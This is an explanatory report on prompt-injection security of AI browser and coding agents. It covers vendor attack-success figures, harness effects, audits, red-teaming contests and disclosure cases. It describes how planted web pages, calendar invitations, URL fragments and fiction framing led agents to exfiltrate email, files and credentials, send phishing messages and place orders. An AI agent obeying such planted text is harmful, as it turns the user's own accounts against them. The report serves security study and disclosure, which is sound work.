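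Adaptive attackers vary in strength, and Anthropic's results on coding tasks show how much this matters. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reported in July that Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, and in September it reported 2.68% for the same model. The later test included the switches to Opus 4.8 that users experience, and Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests.

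Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on a wider range of attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and broke all 40 scenarios. Three figures published for Opus 5 within six weeks ranged from about half a percent to more than 90%.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with injection scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
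| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Scanning for injections helped considerably, except with Sonnet 5. It did much less to reduce the number of scenarios that Shade could break at least once. With scanning on, the stronger attacker still broke all 40 scenarios with Opus 5 and 36 of them with Fable 5.1. A low success rate per attempt protects a user less when the attacker can make 200 attempts.

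The results for Fable 5.1 are the most encouraging. None of the 2,826 requests it answered itself led to a successful attack. Safety classifiers sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8 instead, and every successful attack in Fable 5.1's row was against Opus 4.8. The classifiers may have sent Opus 4.8 the attacks most likely to succeed, though, so the result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the whole set.

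Anthropic reasonably calls the stronger test "highly permissive". The attacker practised on the same scenarios it was later tested on, which a criminal usually cannot do, and repeated failures on a real service would raise the chance of detection. The result also concerns coding rather than browsing. Against graphical interfaces, even a version of Shade optimised directly on the test scenarios succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. But the browser test has no equivalent of the stronger attacker, so the published results don't show whether the 0% result would hold against one.

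Anthropic also corrected some earlier figures after Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it. With extended reasoning turned off, the attack success rate against Opus 5 on graphical interfaces was 3.57%, not the 0.39% that Anthropic had published in July. The company disclosed the error in its September system card, but an outsider could not have discovered it from the published table.

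Outside researchers can use their own scenarios instead of a vendor's. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic regarded the behaviour as working as designed.

### The same model in different agents

Most vendor figures describe a model, but users run the model inside a harness, the software that turns web pages into input for the model and the model's decisions into clicks. In *Harness Matters*, Wu and colleagues measured how much the harness affects security. They combined six open-source harnesses with seven models and gave each combination 505 attack tasks. The page contained an injection in 158 tasks and was deceptive in 187. In the other 160, the user was the attacker.

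The researchers first had to deal with a flaw in many benchmarks, which is that an incompetent agent looks secure. If an attack tries to make an agent download a file and the agent cannot work the download button, the attack fails, but no defence stopped it. Wu and colleagues therefore paired every attack with a harmless task that needed the same steps. If the agent failed at both, they left the case out. The success rate is then

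$$\text{ASR} = \frac{A}{T - C},$$

where $A$ is the number of successful attacks, $T$ is the number of attack tasks, and $C$ is the number of cases in which the agent could do neither version. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed and the agent was incapable in 40 cases. A simple count gives 20%, whereas this formula gives 33%.

Across all the open-source combinations of harness and model, 32.55% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 33.54% for injections and 35.27% for deceptive pages. The harness made a large difference even with the same model. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 83.79% of attacks and another agent, Skyvern 2.0, resisted 42.89%. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between tasks, the harness, the model and the particular combination of the two all affected the outcome.

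The ranking of models can reverse from one agent to another. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 77.10% of attacks and GPT-4o resisted 60.88%, but inside Agent-E, GPT-4o did better, with 83.79% against 75.19%. A company that chooses a model by its system card score and then runs it in a different harness may not get the security it expects.

Skyvern 2.0 was the most capable harness, able to handle 85.25% of the tasks, but it was also one of the least secure. Agent-E could handle only 61.33%, but it resisted the most attacks even after the researchers corrected for its lower capability. An agent that is better at following instructions on a page will also carry out more of an attacker's instructions, unless something checks whether each step serves the user. In follow-up tests, Wu and colleagues found that agents resisted malicious pages better when the harness filtered the model's input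 and tied its plans to the user's original goal.

The study also tested two commercial agents with their default models. Injections succeeded in 14.29% of cases against Gemini Computer Use and 16.67% against Claude Computer Use. Deceptive pages succeeded in 25.51% of cases against the Gemini agent and 22.12% against the Claude agent. The Gemini agent ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against that model 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, while this study found higher rates with a single run. The Claude agent ran on Haiku 4.5, for which Anthropic had reported attack success rates of 12.0% without safeguards and 2.4% with them in November 2025. The studies used different attacks and settings, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the lowest figure for each agent would form too favourable a view of its security.

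Wu and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, limited to methods that at least two earlier studies had shown to work, so their figures are more likely to understate than overstate what an adaptive attacker could do to the same agents. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are old, and the newest Claude model in the open-source tests was Opus 4.5. The finding about harnesses should hold for longer than the individual rates, because it comes from comparing agents that use the same model.

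### How often agents meet attacks

An agent that follows 30% of injections does no harm if it never sees one, and an agent that follows 0.1% can do a great deal if it sees them constantly. Suppose an agent reads $N$ pages in a year, a share $q$ of them carries an attack meant for such agents, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$. If the pages are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in the year is

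$$R = 1 - (1 - qp)^N,$$

which is close to $Nqp$ when the result is small.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages a year for each user, one page in 100,000 contains an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. Each user's risk is then about one in 1,000 per year. An individual might accept that, but among a million users, about 1,000 would be successfully attacked each year. If the vendor cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1% while attacks become ten times as common, the risk stays the same.

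Vendors measure $p$ in their laboratories, but $q$ is hard to measure because it depends on what strangers put on the web. *BrowseSafe++* confirmed injections in more than 50,000 of the pages Perplexity collected for the study, which suggests that injections are fairly common on real pages. To turn this count into a rate of attacks, we would also need to know how many pages the agent read in total and how many of the injections were meant to do harm.

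Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a survey of live web pages in March 2026, and Google published one in April. Unlike laboratory tests, such surveys can show that people are planting instructions for AI systems and what those instructions are. But they cover only public pages, so they miss private email, direct messages and anything else that requires a login, which is where agents handle the most sensitive information. They also find only the injections their methods are designed to detect, and would probably miss a deceptive form that contains no instruction to an AI.

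The number of planted pages is also a poor measure of how often agents read them. Agents may never visit any of a million abandoned pages with hidden text, while thousands of agents could read one malicious review on a popular shop's site. The user's task matters too, since an agent comparing products reads much more text from strangers than one filling in a form on a government site.

In some attacks, the attacker can control $q$. An attacker can email a particular person and wait for the agent to process the inbox. Exposure is then almost certain, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the success rate. In its September system card, Anthropic noted that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a specific victim.

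Such mass mailings are harder to predict because successes cluster. If every copy of a message had an independent 0.1% chance of success, a million copies read by agents would deceive about 1,000 of them. In Anthropic's tests, though, a few scenarios account for most of the successes, while attacks in the rest always fail. A particular message might therefore fail against nearly every copy of the same agent, or work against a large share of them until the vendor notices. An attacker can also test messages first, using their own account with the agent, and send only one that works.

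To establish that an attack harmed a user, someone has to show that an agent read a particular page, that the page changed what the agent did, and that the user lost something as a result. Success rates and counts of planted pages don't establish this. Most of the evidence is in the record of the agent's session, which the vendor or user holds and outside researchers searching the web cannot see. Victims may not think to check it, because a payment or email the agent sent from their account looks much like one they sent themselves.

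## Testing by outsiders before release

A vendor can let outsiders attack or use an agent before most customers have it. The three usual ways differ in who takes part and how much anyone else finds out.

| | Who takes part | What they can reach | What the vendor gets | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned audit | A security firm the vendor pays | The unreleased product | Working attacks and advice on design | What the firm and the vendor choose to publish |
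| Public competition | Anyone who signs up | Models under false names, in simulated tasks | Thousands of attacks on its own models | Success rates by model and a few of the attacks |
| Limited preview | Selected customers | The real product, in their own browsers | Experience of ordinary use | Mostly the vendor's own test results |

### An audit of one browser

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser in April 2025, about three months before release. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the work.

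The auditors began with a threat model, a map of where a system keeps valuable data and how an attacker might reach it. They divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's computer, which held cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. They then looked at the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the user's history. Each tool moved data between the zones, so a page that misled the assistant could use them to take data from the user's accounts.

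Next, the auditors built malicious pages to test whether this would work. In every test, the user asked only for a summary of a page. The auditors found four weaknesses. The assistant often obeyed a page's directions about how to summarise it. It also trusted text that posed as a security check, as a message from the system running the assistant, or as a request from the user. The auditors used these weaknesses, alone and in combination, to write five exploits that each sent the user's Gmail messages to a server outside the user's control.

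One exploit worked only because its text contained accidental errors. When the auditors corrected the errors, Comet recognised the message as fraudulent. If they had tested only the corrected version, they might have concluded that Comet could resist that kind of attack.

Trail of Bits made five recommendations for companies that build such products:

- map the trust boundaries and data flows before release
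- treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust
- attack the product regularly, using a growing library of techniques
- give the agent only the permissions its main function needs
- validate and monitor what the model reads, as with any other untrusted input

The second is hard to act on because separating instructions from data is an unsolved problem, but a vendor can act on the first and fourth without solving it.

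Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits published no retest results and referred readers to Perplexity's publications for the fixes. The Trail of Bits account therefore doesn't show whether Perplexity blocked the five exploits, corrected the four weaknesses, or cut the route from a web page to the inbox. Blocking the exploits would be the easiest of these fixes but would protect users the least.

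Others found more problems after the launch. Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet (Fortune, 2025). In the 2026 SOPBench tests, Comet wrote private data into an attacker's page in more than 60% of runs. These later attacks were different, so the findings don't contradict Polley, but they do show that closing the gaps an auditor found can leave others open.

An audit covers only one version of an agent, whose behaviour depends heavily on a model that the vendor may replace every few months. Audits of ordinary software have the same limit, but engineers can see what has changed in the code. SOPBench ran Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which existed when Trail of Bits did its audit. Any resistance that Perplexity had trained into an earlier model would not automatically carry over. The threat model should stay useful for longer, because an assistant with the same tools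 can still move data between the same places.

A vendor can keep outsiders involved beyond a single audit. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, July 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

### Competitions with thousands of attackers

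An audit depends on the ideas of a few specialists, while a public contest can draw on more people. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run a public platform called Arena, where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

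Two of its contests focused on agents and produced detailed papers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored both contests alongside several large AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the contest held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the one held in late 2025.

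| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring contest, participants attacked agents that had simulated tools and written policies in areas such as finance and healthcare. Several of the models had not yet been released. An AI judge scored each attack, and participants could appeal to human experts at the institute. Participants got every model to break its rules in every scenario.

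Participants could attack the agent either by talking to it as its user or by planting text in material it would read. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation.

The later contest used only planted text and set a harder goal. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an important deadline as read and left it out of its summary. A program checked what the agent had done, and an AI judge scored what it told the user. Eight of the 41 scenarios involved operating a graphical interface, as many web agents do.

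Contestants had advantages over criminals because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks within a single turn. But real attackers may spread an attack over several turns, which the contest did not allow.

Successful attacks were cheap to obtain, averaging about $2.80 each in prize money in the spring and $4.60 in late 2025, not counting the cost of running the contests. But many were near copies of one another, so each new idea cost much more.

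A few participants had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios each. Four of the families each came from a single participant. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A vendor that hires two or three auditors could easily miss the person who would have thought of such an attack, which is a good argument for letting hundreds of people test the agent.

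The contest tested many models at once, so it also showed which attacks transfer between them. Of 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor should therefore treat a successful attack on a competitor's most resistant model as a sign that its own models may be vulnerable.

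### How winning attacks become a benchmark

The organisers built a benchmark from the spring entries by filtering them with a stricter AI judge and then sampling up to five attacks for each pairing of scenario and model. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks against 19 models, some of which were not in the contest. For the later benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine attacks per pairing and kept 2,679.

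A successful attack doesn't always work a second time, even on the same model. When the researchers reran the later attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, at least half succeeded again, but many failed. So if a vendor tries a reported attack once and it fails, the report may still be correct.

The organisers keep most of the attacks private to prevent misuse and stop vendors from training models on the test. In the later contest, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, received the full set. The public received the software for running the tests and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. Outsiders can test their own attacks with this software, but they have to ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark.

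The benchmark contains some of the attacks that the companies received, so a company could raise its next model's score by training on them, without making the model much better at resisting new attacks. Gray Swan addresses this by continuing to run contests. By August 2026, it had held further rounds in the first quarter and in April, June, July and August. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 public contests as sources of attacks for its tests.

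Andy Zou, who works on Arena, argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) that contests are better than fixed tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes a similar case, and CAISI plans to use the contest data to improve its own measurements. Both Zou and CAISI have an interest in the method, since Zou's company sells testing and CAISI helped analyse the contest, but the much higher success rates of adaptive attackers support their argument.

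Contest entries also help train automated attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) shows what such an attacker adds to a vendor's own tests. The AI company Reflection planned to release the Beam model's weights, which a vendor cannot take back once people have downloaded them. Reflection's own tests used one fixed attack message, which succeeded in 3.1% and 3.6% of episodes. A short written policy telling the agent to ignore instructions in the material it read lowered these rates to 0.3% and zero.

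Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, which had learned from techniques used in Arena. Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but Shade found at least one working attack in most scenarios across prompt injection and three other test categories. Reflection also bought 1,500 hours of human testing. The human testers' list of 13 subjects ranged from biological weapons to privacy but did not include prompt injection, so paying for human testing doesn't guarantee that anyone looked for this weakness.

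Both 2025 contests tested models in simulated environments. Gray Swan's newest contest, held in October and early November 2026, came closer to testing finished products because it used the harnesses that companies ship. It offered $300,000, paid by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection.

Gray Swan may find it harder to attract enough good attackers. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people had joined Arena's online community, which Fredrikson said would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep its members. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* reports more than 23,000 participants, but membership is a poor measure of skill when a few individuals produce the most important attacks.

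Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. It vets the participants, who sign non-disclosure agreements. Skilled attackers can then test a dangerous model without it being available to everyone, but the public may never learn what the attackers found.

### A preview for 1,000 customers

Unlike auditors and contestants, who try to break an agent, customers in a limited preview mostly use it for work. Anthropic opened its preview of Claude for Chrome on 26 August 2025, according to PPC Land. The 1,000 places went to Max subscribers, who applied through a waiting list.

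Anthropic wanted "trusted testers" who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browsers and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. It advised them to start with sites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. The company hoped to learn what people ask an agent to do, which sites they visit and what malicious content looks like in practice. It planned to use what it learned to improve its models, its classifiers and the permissions users can set.

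Those precautions protected the testers, but they also made the preview a less demanding test, because people who avoid their bank's website cannot find out how the agent behaves there.

A preview of this size is also unlikely to meet many attacks. Suppose that each tester's agent read 10,000 pages a year and that one page in 100,000 carried an attack, the invented numbers used earlier. The preview lasted about three months before Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, so each agent would have read about 2,500 pages. With $U$ testers, $N$ pages each and a share $q$ of pages carrying an attack, the expected number of attacks is

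$$U \times N \times q = 1{,}000 \times 2{,}500 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 25.$$

At the 11.2% success rate Anthropic measured in its own tests in August, fewer than three of the 25 attacks would have worked, and testers might not have noticed even those. If attacks were ten times as common, testers would have encountered 250, enough for Anthropic to learn something about real attackers. With only 25, Anthropic would mainly have learned about ordinary use, such as how often the safeguards interrupted harmless tasks.

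Before releasing the extension more widely, Anthropic wanted to consider more kinds of attack and bring attack success rates "much closer to zero", though it set no target figure. It began the wider release in November, when the lowest rate was 1.4%. Its published evidence came from an internal automated attacker and did not include a count of the attacks testers had encountered. Outsiders could see that the safeguards had improved on Anthropic's test, but they couldn't tell what the preview had contributed.

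OpenAI launched its Atlas browser much more widely. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that people were sharing successful attacks on social media. In one demonstration, a web page used the agent to replace the contents of the user's clipboard with malicious links, which the user might later paste and open. OpenAI had been testing and strengthening its defences long before the launch. The wide release attracted people who wanted to break the browser, but its users were by then exposed to the flaws those people found.

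### Human testers and automated attackers

Vendors also attack their own agents with software, which is faster than hiring people and keeps the results inside the company. In a November 2025 announcement, Anthropic nevertheless said human researchers were better at finding creative attacks, but it gave no figures to support this.

A month later, OpenAI described its automated attacker for Atlas. The attacker could see the agent's private reasoning, use the company's knowledge of its own defences, and run on large amounts of computing power. It learned to lead an agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also used the results to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and said it could add techniques seen in real attacks to the same process.

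In July 2026, OpenAI announced a stronger attacker called GPT-Red, which it had trained against defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find harder attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. According to the security company Alice, the comparison used scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen before, in a copy of an existing prompt injection benchmark.

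The two companies were describing different abilities, though the large gap in OpenAI's results does make Anthropic's statement look out of date as a general rule. OpenAI counted how many set scenarios each side could break, which favours an attacker that can make endless attempts. Anthropic was writing about discovering new kinds of attack.

The evidence that GPT-Red can discover new attacks is weaker. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* describes one of GPT-Red's finds, text that imitates the target model's own reasoning, as novel. GPT-Red may have found a new version of this attack, but contestants had used similar ones more than a year earlier, in the spring of 2025. In the late-2025 contest, this approach had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

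Comparisons between human and automated attackers also depend on the rules each follows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences, alongside separate automated attacks. A person's attack counted as successful only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, while an automated attack needed only the attacker's task to be completed. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so some contestants probably spent time shortening attacks that already worked. Comparing success rates directly would therefore have understated what the people could do.

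OpenAI still relies on human testers for attacks that use images or develop over several turns of conversation, according to gmagazine. Both kinds of attack matter for web agents, many of which work from screenshots and take dozens of steps. In Anthropic's harder browser test of 2026, safeguards that had stopped most of an automated attacker's attempts stopped very few of the professional testers' attacks, which also suggests that human testers remain useful.

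Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI used the attacker GPT-Red to strengthen GPT-5.6 but has not released GPT-Red because it works too well. This is a reasonable precaution, since criminals could use it, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison with human testers or trying GPT-Red on other companies' agents.

An automated attacker also searches only for the kind of failure its makers reward it for finding. OpenAI's automated attackers look for text that misleads a model, so they would probably miss the forged requests that Lee and colleagues used, or the access between sites that Roesner and Kohlbrenner mapped. A vendor could train software to look for either problem, but only after someone had thought of it.

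## How researchers report failures and how vendors answer

Once an agent is on the market, outside researchers can test it without an invitation from the vendor. Those who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure. They first report the flaw privately to the vendor. The vendor triages the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and then fixes it. The researchers retest the product and then publish their findings.

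The process suits ordinary software flaws, which web agents also have. On 27 December 2025, the security company Koi told Anthropic that a malicious web page could send its own requests to Claude's Chrome extension without the user noticing. The extension accepted requests from more web addresses than it should have. Combined with a flaw in a component made by another company, Arkose Labs, this could have let attackers read the user's conversations with Claude or send emails in the user's name. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the extension to accept requests only from the exact address claude.ai, and that Arkose Labs had fixed its component by 19 February.

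Nobody had to argue about whether this was a flaw, because an extension that accepts commands from the wrong address is plainly broken. One test is enough to show the problem, and a stricter check fixes it. Most reports about web agents concern a different kind of failure, in which content on a page misleads the model and the agent then uses abilities its vendor meant it to have. These failures are harder to handle at every step of reporting and response.

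### Nine public cases

The earliest of these reports came from Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that when a user asked only for a summary of a Reddit page, a comment on that page could lead Comet to give an attacker everything needed to take over the user's Perplexity account.

LayerX, a browser security company, reported two weaknesses. In CometJacking, which CyberInsider covered, a malicious link could extract data from services connected to Comet, such as email and calendars. For BioShocking, LayerX built a game that led agents to treat their surroundings as fictional. All six agents tested then copied login credentials from a code repository and gave them to the attacker.

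HashJack, a weakness found by the research group Cato CTRL, let attackers hide instructions for an agent in a web address. Microsoft and Perplexity patched it, but Google declined to, according to Particle.news (*‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*). SecurityWeek reported that the security company SquareX demonstrated that a malicious extension posing as one of Comet's own could install ransomware.

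Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, gave the name PleaseFix to a family of attacks on five agentic browsers. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one in which a calendar invitation led Comet to send files from the user's computer to an attacker. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* covers two more. In one, ChatGPT Atlas sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and arranged an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker. In the other, Claude in Chrome leaked the victim's email and helped an attacker take over their Slack and X accounts.

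The other two cases are the University of Washington study of seven browsers and Trail of Bits' attacks on products it did not name.

| Publication | Reporter and product | Date of report | Vendor's answer | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib: Comet | 25 July 2025 | First fix after two days, further work after a retest | Apparently fixed, though later tests showed otherwise |
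| October 2025 | LayerX, CometJacking: Comet | 27 and 28 August 2025 | "Not applicable" | Unfixed according to LayerX; Perplexity says it patched the flaw independently |
| November 2025 | Cato CTRL, HashJack: Copilot in Edge, Comet, Gemini in Chrome | By October 2025 | Microsoft and Perplexity fixed it, Google declined | Fixed in two of three products |
| November 2025 | SquareX: Comet | 4 November 2025 | None, according to SquareX; Perplexity says it could not open the report | Unfixed; Perplexity added protections around the time of publication |
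| 2026 | Trail of Bits: unnamed products | Not stated | Declined coordinated disclosure | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Zenity Labs: Comet | 22 October 2025 | Rated critical, two patches | Fixed, though Zenity later got past the second patch |
| Spring 2026 | Roesner and Kohlbrenner: seven browsers | More than 60 days earlier | Three constructive replies, one refusal (OpenAI), three vendors silent | No fixes reported |
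| June 2026 | LayerX, BioShocking: six products | October 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI fixed it, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report, three vendors silent | Fixed in one of six products |
| August 2026 | Zenity: Atlas and Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the report, Anthropic classed it as "informative" | Unpatched |

In just two of the nine cases, Brave's and Zenity's first, the researchers believed at publication that the vendor had fixed everything they reported, and in both they later found that the fix was incomplete. Perplexity's Comet appears in seven of the cases, so the public knows more about how Perplexity handles reports than about how any other vendor does.

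### Reproducing the failure

A vendor usually begins triage by trying to reproduce the problem. One attempt is enough for a flaw like the one Koi found, but an agent may follow an injection on one run and ignore it on the next. If an attack works one time in five and the runs are independent, three attempts will all fail 51% of the time, so a vendor that stops after three would dismiss about half of the valid reports of such attacks. An attack may also fail because the vendor has updated the model since the researcher's test. The update may have solved the problem, or the agent may only have stopped responding to that particular wording.

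Researchers can help by stating how often an attack worked. LayerX reported that BioShocking worked on all six agents but did not say how many times it ran the attack. Zenity's researchers refined their calendar attack on their own test accounts until it worked reliably with a wide range of ordinary requests. A vendor can reproduce such a reliable attack more easily. Zenity warns that criminals can practise the same way and then need only one attempt against the real target, although that much practice also gives the vendor a chance to notice them.

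### Finding the company responsible

An ordinary flaw is usually the responsibility of whoever wrote the faulty code. Even when Koi found a flaw that involved two companies, the responsibility was easy to divide, and each company fixed its own part.

The BioShocking weakness affected products from six vendors. LayerX reported it to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and three small companies (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) ten days later, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. The three small companies never replied. Each vendor handled its own report, and OpenAI's fix did not protect users of the other five products. A researcher who finds a weakness of this kind may have to manage six disclosures at once, each with a different contact and a different answer.

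Responsibility can also be unclear within a single attack. Zenity showed that an attacker who hijacked Perplexity's Comet browser could take over a user's account with 1Password, a password manager. According to Zenity (2026), 1Password replied that the root cause lay in the browser. That is reasonable, since 1Password had received what looked like valid requests from the account's owner.

The Amazon order is a harder case. Atlas's code prevented the agent from pressing the final purchase button, and Zenity's researchers could not get past that limit. But Amazon's own AI shopping assistant completed the order when Atlas sent it a request. OpenAI's limit worked as designed, and Amazon's assistant carried out what appeared to be a customer's request. To prevent the purchase, OpenAI would have to restrict the messages Atlas sends to other companies' assistants, or Amazon would have to check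 whether a request comes from a person.

### Deciding whether it is a flaw

Several vendors rejected reports because they did not consider the reported behavior a flaw. Perplexity found "no security impact" in CometJacking. Google rated HashJack as low severity and labelled it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" for Gemini in Chrome. Microsoft, however, had fixed the same weakness in Edge on 27 October 2025, and Perplexity issued its final fix on 18 November. Anthropic labelled Zenity's reports on Claude in Chrome "informative", which generally means that a report is worth knowing about but does not require a fix.

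OpenAI held Roesner and Kohlbrenner to a stricter standard of proof, declining their report because they had not supplied an end-to-end attack, from a working injection to the resulting harm. This standard gives triagers a clear test and filters out speculation, but it makes the report depend on whichever injection works at the time. If OpenAI trains the agent to resist that injection, the demonstration fails, but the agent can still read embedded pages from other sites. That was the weakness the researchers wanted to report, and an attacker with a better injection could still exploit it.

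A reported flaw's classification can rise after the first assessment. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described hidden instructions that made Comet display phishing links. According to an update to it, Perplexity reassessed the flaw after the initial disclosure and raised its classification. Zenity reported the theft of local files on 22 October 2025, and Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports, raised the issue to the highest severity level 30 days later.

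Perplexity also told TIME that LayerX's CometJacking report was poorly worded and that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification. Perplexity said it "later identified the issue independently and patched it", and that nobody had exploited the flaw. If Perplexity did find and patch the issue, the label "not applicable" was wrong, whoever was to blame for the misunderstanding.

### Fixing one example or the whole class

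Brave's report on Comet shows how much those two goals can differ. Perplexity acknowledged the report and released a fix within two days. Brave retested the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 13 August 2025, the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with "the kind of attack described here", so Chaikin and Sahib reported it again.

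Perplexity's head of communications nevertheless said, "This vulnerability is fixed," according to PPC Land. Both statements could be true if Perplexity had stopped the attack Brave demonstrated but not others like it. Two months later, Brave found that instructions could also reach Comet through screenshots. Brave's October post described flaws in more than one vendor's product, and Willison noted that the post did not make clear whether the vendors had fixed them.

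Retesting is unreliable for the same reason that reproducing an attack is. A patch that lowers an attack's success rate from 80% to 20% will pass three retests in a row about half the time. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 5% of the time, a researcher would need to see it fail 59 times in a row, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Even then, the result would apply only to the version of the attack that was tested.

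Perplexity responded to Zenity's report by changing the browser's code so that the agent could not open local files, even if a page or the user told it to, rather than only training the agent to be more careful with them. It also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs praised the change for treating the agent itself as untrusted.

Perplexity released the first version of this block on 23 January 2026, and four days later Zenity found another way to reach the same files. Perplexity began addressing that bypass the same day and released a second patch on 11 February, which Zenity confirmed two days later. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers later bypassed the second patch too and told Perplexity, but it does not say whether Perplexity has fixed the latest bypass.

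Zenity interprets this as evidence that each fix stopped only the exact route in the report. That is true, but the block still helped because it turned part of an AI problem into an ordinary programming problem. A gap in the block does not depend on how persuasive a web page is, so programmers can find it, fix it and write a test to make sure it stays closed. No similar test can confirm that a model will ignore every deceptive calendar invitation. Other risks remain, since an agent that cannot open local files can still misuse the user's email.

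Zenity Labs did not expect a patch for the Atlas attacks it reported to OpenAI. Its *Grand Theft Atlas* attributes the weakness to the basic design of agentic browsers, which no single code change would fix. OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February 2026, 37 days after receiving it, and wrote that resistance to prompt injection was an active area of work. This response was consistent with the company's stated goal, in December 2025, of making attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". Under this approach, a report may help OpenAI train its next model, but the researcher never receives a date on which the flaw was fixed.

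Some delays have causes other than the difficulty of AI. Manifold Security told Anthropic that a fake click could start some of the built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, the vulnerable code stayed the same through eight updates, up to a version released on 7 July 2026. Checking whether a click is genuine is ordinary programming, and Anthropic had fixed the extension flaw Koi reported, so the delay probably had more to do with priorities than the limits of language models.

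### Publishing without a fix

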